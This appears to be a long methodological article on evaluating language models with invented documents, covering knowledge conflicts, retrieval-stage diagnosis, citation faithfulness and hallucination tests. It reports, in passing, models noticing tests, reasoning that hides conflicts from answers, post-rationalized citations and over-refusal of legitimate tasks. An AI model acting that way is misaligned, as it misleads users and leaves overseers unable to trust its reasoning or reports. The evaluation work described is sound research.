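| "According to the attached text, how many categories does section 5 list?" | Reading | 23 |
| "Using your own knowledge, how many categories did section 5 list? The attached copy may contain errors." | Recall in the presence of a misleading text | 14 |
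| "How many categories did section 5 list?" | Which source the model prefers, and whether it mentions the conflict | The tester has to decide in advance |

The grader needs clear wording too, especially if it is another language model. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o grade answers against a reference and told it not to check the facts. One passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home with remedies including sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model's answer matched the reference answer, "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 graded examples, GPT-4o agreed with people less than the people agreed with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). Testers who use false documents should check by hand some of the answers that a model marks wrong.

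### Whether a model should follow the document

A person who asks what notice period a contract requires wants the number in that contract, even if nearly every other contract has a different one. But if someone pastes in a medicine leaflet and asks "What is the dose?", they want to know how much to take, and a model that repeats a misprint from the leaflet could cause harm.

Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Kortukov and colleagues want models to adopt the document's answer, which makes sense because their documents are real and fix the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues also score a model as correct when it follows an altered scientific paper, because they want to know whether its answers depend on the evidence. Sun and colleagues argue that the right source to rely on depends on the task. Jeripity Venkata points out that a model that nearly always follows its documents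 is easy to correct but also easy to mislead.

A model often cannot tell why it disagrees with a document. If a pasted statute has a different tax rate from the one the model remembers, the document may contain an error, or the legislature may have changed the rate after the model's training ended. Always following either the document or memory would be wrong in one of these cases. A model that gives the document's figure and mentions that it remembers a different one would help the user in both.

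Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue for this kind of disclosure in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*. They think that as the possible harm increases, a model should become more likely to point out a conflict and less willing to carry out the task. To test whether current models do this, they chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that all five of their models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents supporting a wrong answer to each question, in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article.

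In a multiple-choice version, which also included questions from two older tests, the models usually chose the document's answer. Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least. Models were much more likely to keep the right answer when they mentioned the conflict, though Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and chose the document's answer anyway.

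The researchers then gave the models realistic tasks based on the false documents. Some were low-stakes, such as updating a personal blog, and others were high-stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 usually did the work but corrected the false claim more often than any other model. Only these two were less willing to do high-stakes tasks than low-stakes ones. None of the five models mentioned conflicts much more often in high-stakes tasks.

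Plausibility made a much bigger difference. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Users most need help with plausible errors, since they are least likely to notice those themselves. However, the plausibility ratings came from the models, and experts might have rated the documents differently.

Disclosing conflicts can also cause problems. The models occasionally reported a conflict with documents based on correct answers, and sometimes did not fully carry out tasks based on them. A lawyer who asks for a summary of an unusual contract may not want a warning about every clause that differs from the norm. A model that refuses to draft a leaflet because its own information is out of date does not make anyone safer. A test should therefore include correct documents as well as false ones, so that a model cannot get a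 good score by objecting to everything.

### Reasoning and further training

A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to detect a conflict, but its answer does not always mention it. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in their answers. Chat products often hide the reasoning, so users would not see the objection. Claude, by contrast, mentioned the conflict much more often in its answers than in its reasoning.

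More reasoning does not remove the advantage of familiar material either. Tighidet and colleagues compared Wikipedia introductions with renamed versions, running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. The gap between real and invented versions was 3.1 points at low effort and about 4.4 points at medium and high effort, an increase small enough to be due to chance.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, found that a model's written reasoning often reveals little about why it chose one source over the other. One document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this in one conversation and rejected it in another. Both times, it mentioned in its reasoning that Seki was an astronomer, helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar.

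Across 71 such pairs from eight models, a program scored the similarity of the two explanations at 0.784, compared with 0.817 when a model gave the same answer twice and 0.140 for explanations of unrelated questions. Some of the similarity is unavoidable, since any two accounts of Seki are likely to mention the comet. But the explanations did not show why the model had chosen one answer over the other. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed reliably with its answer.

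Further training can make a model less responsive to its documents while raising its ordinary test scores. Xu and colleagues studied on-policy distillation, in which a small "student" model writes answers and a larger "teacher" model guides it word by word. They measured how often the student showed "evidence bypass", meaning that it answered a question about a paper correctly, then repeated that answer after the researchers changed the paper to support a different answer. The table shows the results for a student with 4 billion parameters on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers.

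| Student model | Correct on original papers | Correct on altered papers | Evidence bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| After standard distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |
| After training on pairs of papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% |

An ordinary test would have shown only the improvement from 49.0% to 52.4%. Bypass increased most, by about 20 points, on questions where the student had most strongly favoured the original answer before distillation, and by about 5 points where that preference was weakest. This suggests that distillation strengthened the student's existing beliefs. The distilled student also declined to answer less often when the researchers deleted the evidence.

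Standard distillation uses only original papers, in which memory and the document often support the same answer, so the student can do well without relying on the document. Training on pairs of papers with different answers to the same question removed much of the problem. Showing the teacher which passage contained the answer worked even better, reducing bypass to 14.8%, but someone has to mark the passages in advance. These students are far smaller than commercial models, which may respond differently.

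### Documents that look fake

In March 2024, Anthropic was testing its new model Claude 3 Opus on "needle in a haystack" tasks, in which researchers hide one sentence in a large amount of unrelated text and ask about it. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude 3 knew when researchers were testing it*, Anthropic engineer Alex Albert wrote that the model seemed to detect one of these tests. When asked about a hidden sentence on pizza toppings, it answered the question but added that the sentence did not fit with the rest of the text and might be a joke or a test of its attention.

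Opus answered despite its suspicion. The sentence was also easy to spot because it had nothing to do with the documents around it. An invented statute entirely about copyright would not have this flaw, though a model might still notice that Dorvania does not exist.

Implausible claims in a document have a clearer effect on answers. Jeripity Venkata chose false names at random from the right category, which produced some impossible statements. One made Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE, the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Another credited *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008, to a director who had died decades earlier. Claims like these accounted for a minority of the 60 cases in which Llama 4 Maverick rejected a document shown on its own. In most of the others, the model could already answer correctly. A tester who replaces names should therefore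 check dates and places, or the model may reject the document for a reason unrelated to the strength of its memory.

An absurd claim about a real person both looks fake and contradicts what the model knows, so these cases cannot show which of the two made the model reject it. Models seem to handle material much better when it is obviously invented but contradicts nothing they know. In tests by Basmov and colleagues, models answered simple questions about the imaginary Zogloxians almost perfectly, and in tests by Tighidet and colleagues, models did better on fully renamed documents than on half-renamed ones. But neither experiment measured whether the models suspected they were being tested, and newer models may be more likely to suspect it.

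A tester can measure the effect of suspicion with matched pairs. Each question would appear once with the Dorvanian Act alone and once with an added sentence explaining that Dorvania is fictional and that the model should answer as if the Act were in force. If the scores are the same, recognising that the Act is invented probably makes little difference on these questions. If the explanation raises the score, some of the failures without it may have come from suspicion rather than poor reading.

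Asking the model afterwards whether the document seemed genuine is a weaker check. Luo and colleagues saw models rate a document fully plausible when asked directly, but object to the same document when asked to use it.

### True events that a model takes for inventions

A model can also mistake a real document for a fake one. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described trying an early version of Google's Gemini 3 that denied the year was 2025. When Karpathy showed it news articles and images as proof, the model called them fakes and pointed to supposed signs that AI had generated them. It accepted the date once Karpathy turned on its web search tool, which he had forgotten to do earlier.

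This is one person's account of one conversation, so it does not show how often models make the mistake. The mistake happens because real events from after a model's training ended are missing from its memory, just as invented events are. The model would reject true news if it treated everything unfamiliar as fake, but it can't accept everything unfamiliar without believing inventions. It needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as the current date or a search result.

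A test made only of invented documents cannot detect excessive suspicion, because a model that calls every document fake would be right every time. The tester can add real articles published after the model's training ended and match them with invented articles of the same length, style and subject. The tester would then ask two questions about each article, first what happened according to the text and then whether the event really took place. A model should answer the first question equally well for real and invented articles. Without search, a sensible answer to the second would often be that the model cannot tell.

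## Telling search, reading and citation errors apart

Suppose a search system wrongly answers that section 5 of Dorvania's Copyright Act lists 19 categories of work. The search may have missed section 5, or the model may have received it and ignored or misread it, as models often did with the long documents in CL-bench. A tester can find the faulty stage by repeating the question and controlling a different part of the system each time.

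### The stages and the runs that test them

A RAG system typically works in five steps.

1. It splits the documents into passages and builds an index of them.
2. It turns the question into a search query and ranks the passages.
3. It puts the top passages into the context. Some systems show the model only titles and previews, and the model chooses which pages to open.
4. The model reads the passages and writes an answer.
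5. The model attaches citations to its claims.

| Run | What the model receives | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | Only the question | Memory and guessing |
| Search alone | Nothing, because the tester inspects the search results directly | Whether search finds the right passages |
| Correct documents supplied | The passages that contain the answer, among irrelevant ones (distractors) | Reading |
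| Full system | Whatever the search finds | All the stages together |
| Altered document | The same passages as before, with one fact changed after a correct answer | Whether the answer depends on the cited passage |

These runs require control over the document collection, which a tester of a live web product does not have.

Testers usually score search by recall, measured here in documents instead of words. If a question requires two pages and the top five results include one of them, "recall at 5" is 50%.

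Memory can hide search failures. Suppose search finds everything needed for a share *s* of the questions, and the model answers a share *a* of those correctly. It also answers a share *m* of the remaining questions from memory or by guessing. The full system's score is then

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *m*.

If *s* is 60% and *a* is 90%, a model that can't answer any of the questions from memory scores 54%. If it can answer 20% of the questions where search fails, it scores 62%, even though its search and reading are no better.

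### SynthWorlds

In *SYNTHWORLDS*, Gu and colleagues measured this advantage with two matched collections of pages, one about real things and one about invented things. They started with part of Wikidata, a knowledge graph that stores facts as a network of links, such as "Ryan Reynolds, born in, Vancouver". They turned that part into the two collections in three steps.

1. A language model gave each named thing an invented name of the same type and kept related names related. Vancouver became Metronis, so the city's namesake, George Vancouver, became Altheon Metronis. The researchers also shifted all dates by the same amount, which preserved their order.
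2. A model wrote a page about each thing using the renamed facts. Writing the invented version first kept the model from adding remembered facts, such as a mention of Vienna on a page about Austria.
3. A model put the real names back, which produced a second set of pages with the same sentence structure.

The researchers then told a model that each invented page described a real thing under a new name, and removed every page whose subject the model could guess. Each finished collection has 6,290 pages and about 161,000 facts. Two people checked 798 facts on 28 pages and found that none contradicted the text.

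There are 1,200 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" and the second replaces Reynolds with an invented equivalent, Derek Veylan. Both questions require the same steps, so the knowledge advantage gap (the score on real names minus the score on invented ones) measures how much familiar names help.

Gu and colleagues tested models in four ways. In the closed-book run, the models answered without any pages. In the one-search run, the system searched once and the model answered. In the third run, the model alternated between searching and reasoning, so each step could guide the next search. In the fourth, the researchers gave the models ten pages, including the two to four they needed and distractors. The table shows F1 scores for two models, with recall at 5 in the last column.

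| Model and run | Real names | Invented names | Gap | Recall, real / invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, one search | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 56.1 / 45.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, alternating | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 58.9 / 52.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, correct pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, closed-book | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 | – |
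| Gemini 2.0 Flash, one search | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 56.1 / 45.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, alternating | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 | 60.6 / 57.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct pages supplied | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 | – |

Closed-book scores on invented names were near zero, which shows that the renaming worked. Compared with the closed-book run, a single search raised both of GPT-5-mini's scores but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points. Alternating between search and reasoning narrowed the gap by 5.2 points. For Gemini, a single search widened the gap by 1.3 points, and alternating narrowed it by 10.3.

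The run with the correct pages supplied suggests that search is the weak stage. Both models did slightly better on invented names than on real ones in that run, so they had no special difficulty reading unfamiliar pages. Gu and colleagues suggest that memories of real things may distract models from the text. In the runs with pages, real names helped the models only when the system had to find the pages itself, and it found fewer of the necessary pages when the names were invented. The search system, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to index the pages, and this indexing may work less well with unfamiliar names.

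An 11-point difference in recall is too small to explain a 25-point gap by itself. Memory probably explains much of the rest. If the search finds the page on Ryan Reynolds but misses the one on Vancouver, the model can still work out from memory that the namesake is George Vancouver. It cannot do this for the invented Derek Veylan. After the earlier correction for closed-book knowledge, GPT-5-mini's one-search scores are about 36% for real names and 24% for invented ones. That 12-point gap is close to the difference in recall, though the check is rough because F1 gives partial credit.

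The gap between scores on real and invented names can narrow because a system gets worse. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b had trouble following the format for alternating search and reasoning. With one search, it scored 41.0 on real names and 20.2 on invented names, a gap of 20.8 points. With alternating search and reasoning, the gap fell to 12.3 points because its score on real names dropped to 30.7, while its score on invented names dropped only to 18.4.

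In another task, the model had to get from one page to another by clicking links, in at most 30 steps. When it could see only the links, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8% of the time with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the pages, the rates rose to 52.3% and 30.6%. A gap remained because real names let a model use its knowledge of the real world to find shortcuts. One model looking for the Brussels metropolitan area reasoned that Ghent was in Belgium and probably linked to pages about Brussels, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium.

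### Worlds generated by rules

Unlike SYNTHWORLDS, which copies the structure of real facts, the program in *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) invents the structure too. It generates family trees and friendships for fictional people, then gives each person a date of birth, a job and a hobby. Templates turn these facts into short articles with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." The researchers tried having Llama 3.3 70B write the articles, but found factual errors in them.

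The program also writes questions, such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?", and computes every correct answer in Prolog. The tester can make reasoning harder by adding steps to the questions, and make search harder by adding people to the world. A world of 100,000 people takes about six minutes to generate, so each test can use a new one.

Gong and colleagues compared three ways of giving models the articles:

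- They put the whole collection into the context. A world of more than about 1,000 people no longer fits in GPT-4o's context.
- They searched once for the four articles most relevant to the question. For the question above, this can find David's article, but the system does not yet know whose article it will need next.
- They let the model search repeatedly as it reasoned.

Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score fell sharply with all three methods as the questions required more steps and the worlds grew. The articles are much simpler than real documents, so difficult prose is unlikely to explain failures on them, and success does not show that a model could find an exception in a badly drafted statute.

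*PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026) used these worlds to train search agents, which are models that decide what to search for and when to stop. Four small models practised on about 55,000 questions and received a reward based on the F1 score of each final answer. The researchers then tested the models on samples of 500 question pairs from SYNTHWORLDS.

| Model | Before: real / invented | Gap before | After: real / invented | Gap after |
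|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 / 9.9 | 7.8 | 34.6 / 34.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 / 15.6 | 8.0 | 39.1 / 40.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 / 3.8 | 4.8 | 30.8 / 27.0 | 3.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 / 10.3 | 7.0 | 26.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 |

Training on fiction improved every score. The fictional worlds contained no facts the models could reuse, so the models must have learned a general search skill. This training practically eliminated the gap for the two Qwen models but slightly widened it for Phi. Training Qwen2.5-3B on the same number of questions about real things instead widened its gap from about 8 points to 11. The real questions still worked better for older tests based on the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 F1 after training on them and 52.2 after training on fiction.

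Kabra and colleagues found that adding details to the training questions made agents do worse on real questions. One such training question was "Who is the friend, whose hobby is reading, of the parent of Alice?" The agents learned to paste the whole question into one search, because an unusual hobby could be enough to find the right article. They no longer practised breaking a question into steps. A tester who adds rare details to a question can create the same shortcut and measure keyword search by mistake.

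### From a search result to an answer

Finding the right page helps only if the model opens it, reads it and stops searching. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested these steps in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* using BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. They chose questions that a model had answered wrongly without searching, then ran two open models, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, as search agents. Each search returned five titles with short previews. The agent could open any of the pages and had 20 rounds to search and read.

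When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the agents opened a page with the decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. When the researchers instead put the decisive passage directly into the context, accuracy was 51.0 percentage points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with an irrelevant passage. These experiments used only 25 or 26 questions per model, so the exact figures are uncertain.

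Nemotron gained less, mainly because it often failed to finish. In 19 of 51 runs with the decisive passage in its context, it kept searching until it reached the limit and returned no answer. Of the 26 answers that the scoring program could parse, 21 were correct. The program rejected some others because Nemotron had put the words "Exact answer" in bold, and four of those were correct. A tester who recorded only right and wrong answers might have blamed all of these failures on Nemotron's reading.

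Better search results did not always help either. In a separate experiment with 100 questions, returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall by 8.6 points but accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

An earlier mistake in the conversation can also affect the reading stage. Pagadala and colleagues turned search off, put passages containing the answer in the context, and compared runs with and without a confident statement of the model's own wrong answer. The statement lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 16.1 points but changed the other three models' accuracy by two points or less. Each run should therefore start in a new conversation.

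### Using memory to find a planted sentence

Some questions require a model to combine a supplied document with what it learned in training. For example, a lawyer may paste in a contract and ask whether it meets the requirements of a well-known statute, without including the statute. Entirely invented material cannot test this combination, because none of it was in the model's training data.

*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) changes the "needle in a haystack" task. In the usual version, the question shares words with the hidden sentence, so the model can look for those words. In the hybrid version, the question asks for "the favorite thing of the person who wrote *The Stranger*". The model has to recall that Albert Camus wrote the book, then find an invented sentence about Camus's favourite thing among unrelated essays.

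When the text contains only one planted sentence, a model can succeed without recalling Camus, because no other sentence mentions anyone's favourite thing. The researchers therefore added up to three decoy sentences about other people. The table shows the average share of the reference answer's words that appeared in each model's response, across many text lengths and positions.

| Model | No decoys | Three decoys |
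|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 97.8% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 95.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.2% | 98.9% |

The three smaller models all scored above 98% on the ordinary version, even with three decoys, so they could evidently find a sentence when the question named its subject. The hybrid failures came from recalling the author or using that name to guide the search. The researchers had chosen books whose authors Mistral and the smaller Llama could name without a document, so those two probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge. Using a larger model helped greatly in the Qwen family but hardly at all in the Llama family.

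The scores also depended on how much the models could write. With a limit of 32 tokens and no decoys, Qwen2.5-72B scored 64.0%. It tended to begin by saying it could not find the information, and the limit cut it off before it gave the answer. Doubling the limit raised its score to the 94.2% in the table.

### Controlling what the search returns

Real search results can be irrelevant, false or from a disreputable site, and often have several of these faults at once. For *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool with a language model that writes one document for each query. They controlled three properties:

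- Trustworthiness is whether the source looks credible. For untrustworthy documents, they used web addresses from a list of misleading and fake sites.
- Relevance is whether the document addresses the query.
- Factuality is whether its claims are true.

The researchers varied one of these properties at a time. All, half or none of the documents had that property, and all of them had the other two. The researchers tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, for a total of 33,600 runs.

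Suspicious sources made little difference to several open models. For example, Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter search agent, gave correct answers 78% to 80% of the time no matter how disreputable the sites looked. Irrelevant documents raised its share of wrong answers from 19.5% to 79.2%. Some systems rejected relevant but false documents less often than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent, declined to answer in 38.0% of runs when every document was irrelevant, but in only 15.2% when every document was false.

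Accuracy alone treats a refusal and a confident mistake as equally bad, so Rousseau and colleagues proposed a reliability-aware score. They multiply the shares of trustworthy, relevant and factual documents to get a reliability *ρ*. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong or badly formatted answer scores 0, and a refusal scores 1 − *ρ*. A refusal thus scores 0 when all the documents are good and 1 when none are trustworthy, none are relevant or none are factual. Running out of searches counts as a refusal.

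The table compares good documents with the average of the three tests in which every document was bad in one way.

| System | Correct, good documents | Correct, bad documents | Reliability-aware score, bad documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| SpiqaDR | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Search-R1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

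The score separates GPT-5-nano, which often declined to answer when its evidence was poor, from Search-R1, which usually gave a wrong answer. But it overrates GPT-5-mini at high effort, which often searched until it reached its limit of 100 searches. A user who waits that long and gets no answer may not consider the model reliable.

When every document was false, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, and every system got at least 10% right. On BrowseComp-Plus, the systems got almost none right. Without any documents, the systems could also answer many HotpotQA questions but almost no BrowseComp-Plus ones, so the correct HotpotQA answers probably came from memory. A system that ignored its search results could therefore look robust on HotpotQA.

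Some of the generated documents were not what the researchers intended. People checked a sample, and in 13 of 69 judgments on supposedly factual documents, they found errors. Each search also returned only one document, so the agents never had to choose among several results.

### What a correct citation proves

Suppose a system answers that the 1909 Act lists 14 categories and cites section 5. Section 5 does support the number, but the model may have remembered 14 and then looked for a passage to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make the claim. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes this causal link as a critical assumption that usually goes unverified.

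A swap test checks whether an answer depends on the document it cites by changing one fact in that document and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The test for Dorvania's Act has four steps.

1. The tester saves the passages from a run in which the system correctly answered "23" and cited section 5.
2. The tester changes 23 to 31 in section 5, along with anything that depends on the number.
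3. The tester runs the question again in a new conversation with the same passages in the same order.
4. The tester compares both the answer and the citation with the originals.

Reusing the passages matters because a new search might return different ones. *FIDES* (2026) uses this kind of edit to test whether models follow retrieved text, and it keeps the passage fixed so that failures cannot come from search.

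| New answer | New citation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Section 5 | The answer depends on section 5. |
| 23 | Another passage that still says 23 | The model used other evidence and cited it. |
| 23 | Section 5 | The citation is wrong, and the answer came from another passage or from memory. |
| Something else, or a refusal | Any | The model misread the edited text or distrusted it. |

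Swap tests work better with invented facts. If a model's answer changes from 14 to 23 after the tester edits the real 1909 Act, the model clearly used the edited text. But the swap does not show that it needed the Act to answer "14", which it might have known from memory. The model may also keep answering "14" despite the edit, as in the knowledge-conflict experiments. Dorvania is invented, so a model cannot know its 23 categories from memory, and the tester only has to check whether another passage contains the number.

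A program can make such edits in bulk. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) has 99,094 questions with passages in which a program replaced a name or other item with another of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. The program could make a suitable substitution in only 56.7% of cases.

### When citations follow the wording

Wallat and colleagues tested faithfulness differently. They left the cited passage unchanged and planted words from the model's answer in another passage. A model should not cite a passage just because it contains a few of those words without context. They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. It cited the altered passage 57% of the time when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, 55% when the model had already cited it for something else, and 12% when the passage was chosen at random.

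Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added runs with nothing planted. Some of the passages they tested were ones the model already cited for another sentence. The model cited these every time, even without planted words, because the researchers had selected them for having a citation. A figure like 55% is therefore hard to interpret if it counts a citation anywhere in the answer.

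Passages without an earlier citation do not have this problem. Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in one such passage and checked whether the citation for the matching sentence moved there. It moved for 14.0% of the sentences on Natural Questions, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other Wikipedia-based sets, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

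The control rate for uncited passages is zero, so the missing control cannot explain why these rates are so far below 57%. The two experiments used different models and scoring rules. Wallat and colleagues counted a new answer only if it repeated the original statement, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every new answer.

The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the planted passage contains some of the answer's words, so a model that cites it could be following the instruction to use the passages. But four words that do not name the film are poor support for the claim. The test shows that wording can attract a citation, but the tester needs a closed-book run or a swap test to find out whether the answer came from memory.

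Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The reward did not depend on citations, so the training did not directly encourage better ones. However, Khan and Bhuyan supplied the passages, and the agents might behave differently when they search for themselves.

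### Automatic scores for grounding

Most measurements of grounding use another model to compare the answer with the documents. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) scored answers to scientific questions this way. GPT-5.5 scored highest for relevance to the question, at 0.756, but only 0.417 for how well the cited text supported its claims. A system that checked and corrected its own evidence and citations scored 0.758 on citation support. However, a test on 47 questions found no statistically significant improvement from the corrections, so other differences between the systems may matter more.

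These scores often have "faithfulness" in their names, but they measure whether the text supports the answer, which Wallat and colleagues call correctness. A model that remembers the right answer and finds a matching passage can get a perfect score.

Some faithfulness scores do not require the documents to support the answer. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a program that counts an answer as faithful if it does not contradict the documents. Systems that searched scored between 0.893 and 0.902. Without documents, the score rose to 0.978 because the answers had nothing to contradict. Testers can catch this flaw by scoring a closed-book run, which should do badly on any real measure of grounding.

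Checking each claim against its source also misses one-sided searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) points out that a report can cite every source correctly and still mislead if the search returned unrepresentative documents. An invented collection makes this easier to measure. A tester could write ten articles that support a Dorvanian copyright reform and ten that oppose it, then count how many of each the system opens before writing its report.

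## Asking about things that do not exist

The earlier tests used the closed-book run to confirm that a model could not say how many categories of work section 5 of Dorvania's Copyright Act lists. The run can also test how a model responds when it has no information to answer from. The model may reply that it knows of no country called Dorvania, search for one if it has a search tool, or make up a number. An answer of "17" is wrong, so a tester can keep the question for a reading test, but the answer counts as a failure in a test for hallucination.

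### What counts as a right answer

The tester can ask about an invented court case, statute, disease or person. The table shows how to score the main kinds of response to a question about an invented court case, and how to score the same responses when the case is real but obscure.

| Response | The case is invented | The case is real but obscure |
|---|---|---|
| "I know of no such case." | Correct | Acceptable, if the model does not know the case |
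| "No such case exists." | Correct, but more certain than memory allows | Wrong |
| A detailed account of the case | Wrong | Correct, if the details are true |
| An account of a real case with a similar name | Wrong, unless the model points out the difference | Wrong, unless the model points out the difference |

The answers "I know of no such case" and "no such case exists" are easy to confuse. A model's failure to recall a case does not show that the case does not exist, because many real rulings left little trace in its training data. A scoring rule that treats the two answers alike will reward a model for overconfidently denying that an invented case exists, and penalize it for honestly saying it knows of no such case when the case is real.

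If the model can search, the tester should also record whether it searched and what the search returned. If a search of a complete case-law database finds nothing, that is good evidence that the case does not exist. The invented item must also stay off the web, because a model that searches for one already published there, such as the fake disease bixonimania, will find pages about it.

### Direct questions and false premises

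The wording can make an invented item easier or harder to notice. *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* is a case that legal researchers made up for a test. A tester could bring it up in three ways:

1. "Is *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong* a real case?"
2. "What did the court decide in *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*?"
3. "Write to my supplier, citing *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*, and ask for payment within 30 days."

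The first question invites doubt. The second contains the false premise that the case exists. The third includes that premise as a small part of a longer task, which the model can complete without considering whether the case is real. A model could pass the first test and fail the third, and the third is closer to what happens when a lawyer has copied a bad citation from somewhere else. To measure the effect of wording, the tester should use the same invented items in all three forms.

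A false premise can also concern something real. If a user asks why a judge dissented in a case where the judge joined the majority, the question creates a knowledge conflict for a model that knows the case. An invented case creates no such conflict, so the model's only warning is the unfamiliar name. The unanswerable questions in *REPLIQA* are easier to check than either kind because the model can compare them with a document.

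### Why invented items need real ones beside them

As with invented documents, a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything if all the items were invented, so the test must also include real but obscure items. Models recognize famous cases like *Brown v. Board of Education*, so mixing them with invented cases would only show that a model can tell the familiar from the unfamiliar.

The numbers in this example are made up. Two models each answer questions about 100 invented cases and 100 obscure real ones.

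| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases accepted as real | 10 | 20 |
| Real cases denied | 60 | 10 |
| Average error | 35% | 15% |

The average error is the mean of the two error rates, so Model A's is (10% + 60%) / 2 = 35%, more than double Model B's. A does worse overall because it denies most of the real cases. Testing on invented cases alone would hide this, since A's error rate on them is half of B's. Even that lead is uncertain, because the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 50-point difference on real cases is far too large to be due to chance.

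The average gives equal weight to the two kinds of case, but most cases users ask about are real. If only 5% were invented, A would be wrong about 57.5% of the time (0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 60%) and B about 10.5%. But a lawyer who cites an invented case may face sanctions, while one who is told that a real case does not exist may only lose time checking. Suppose that accepting an invented case does *c* times as much harm as denying a real one. On the 200 cases in the test, A does 10*c* + 60 units of harm and B does 20*c* + 10, so A is better only if *c* is more than 5. A tester who publishes both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

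### Real and invented court cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) shows why one set of cases is not enough. The researchers tested three models that are now obsolete: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. They gave each model the name, citation and year of a federal case and asked whether it was real, allowing only "yes" or "no". GPT-3.5 made almost no errors in the main test, but every case in it was real, so a model that always answered "yes" would have made none. The researchers therefore repeated the question with invented cases, including *SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong*. The table shows both error rates and the average calculated from them.

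| Court and model | Invented cases accepted | Real cases denied | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, GPT-3.5 | 66.1% | 0.4% | 33% |
| Supreme Court, PaLM 2 | 17.1% | 5.4% | 11% |
| Supreme Court, Llama 2 | 0.0% | 30.3% | 15% |
| Courts of appeals, GPT-3.5 | 79.9% | 0.3% | 40% |
| Courts of appeals, PaLM 2 | 67.4% | 2.5% | 35% |
| Courts of appeals, Llama 2 | 0.0% | 15.7% | 8% |
| District courts, GPT-3.5 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 48% |
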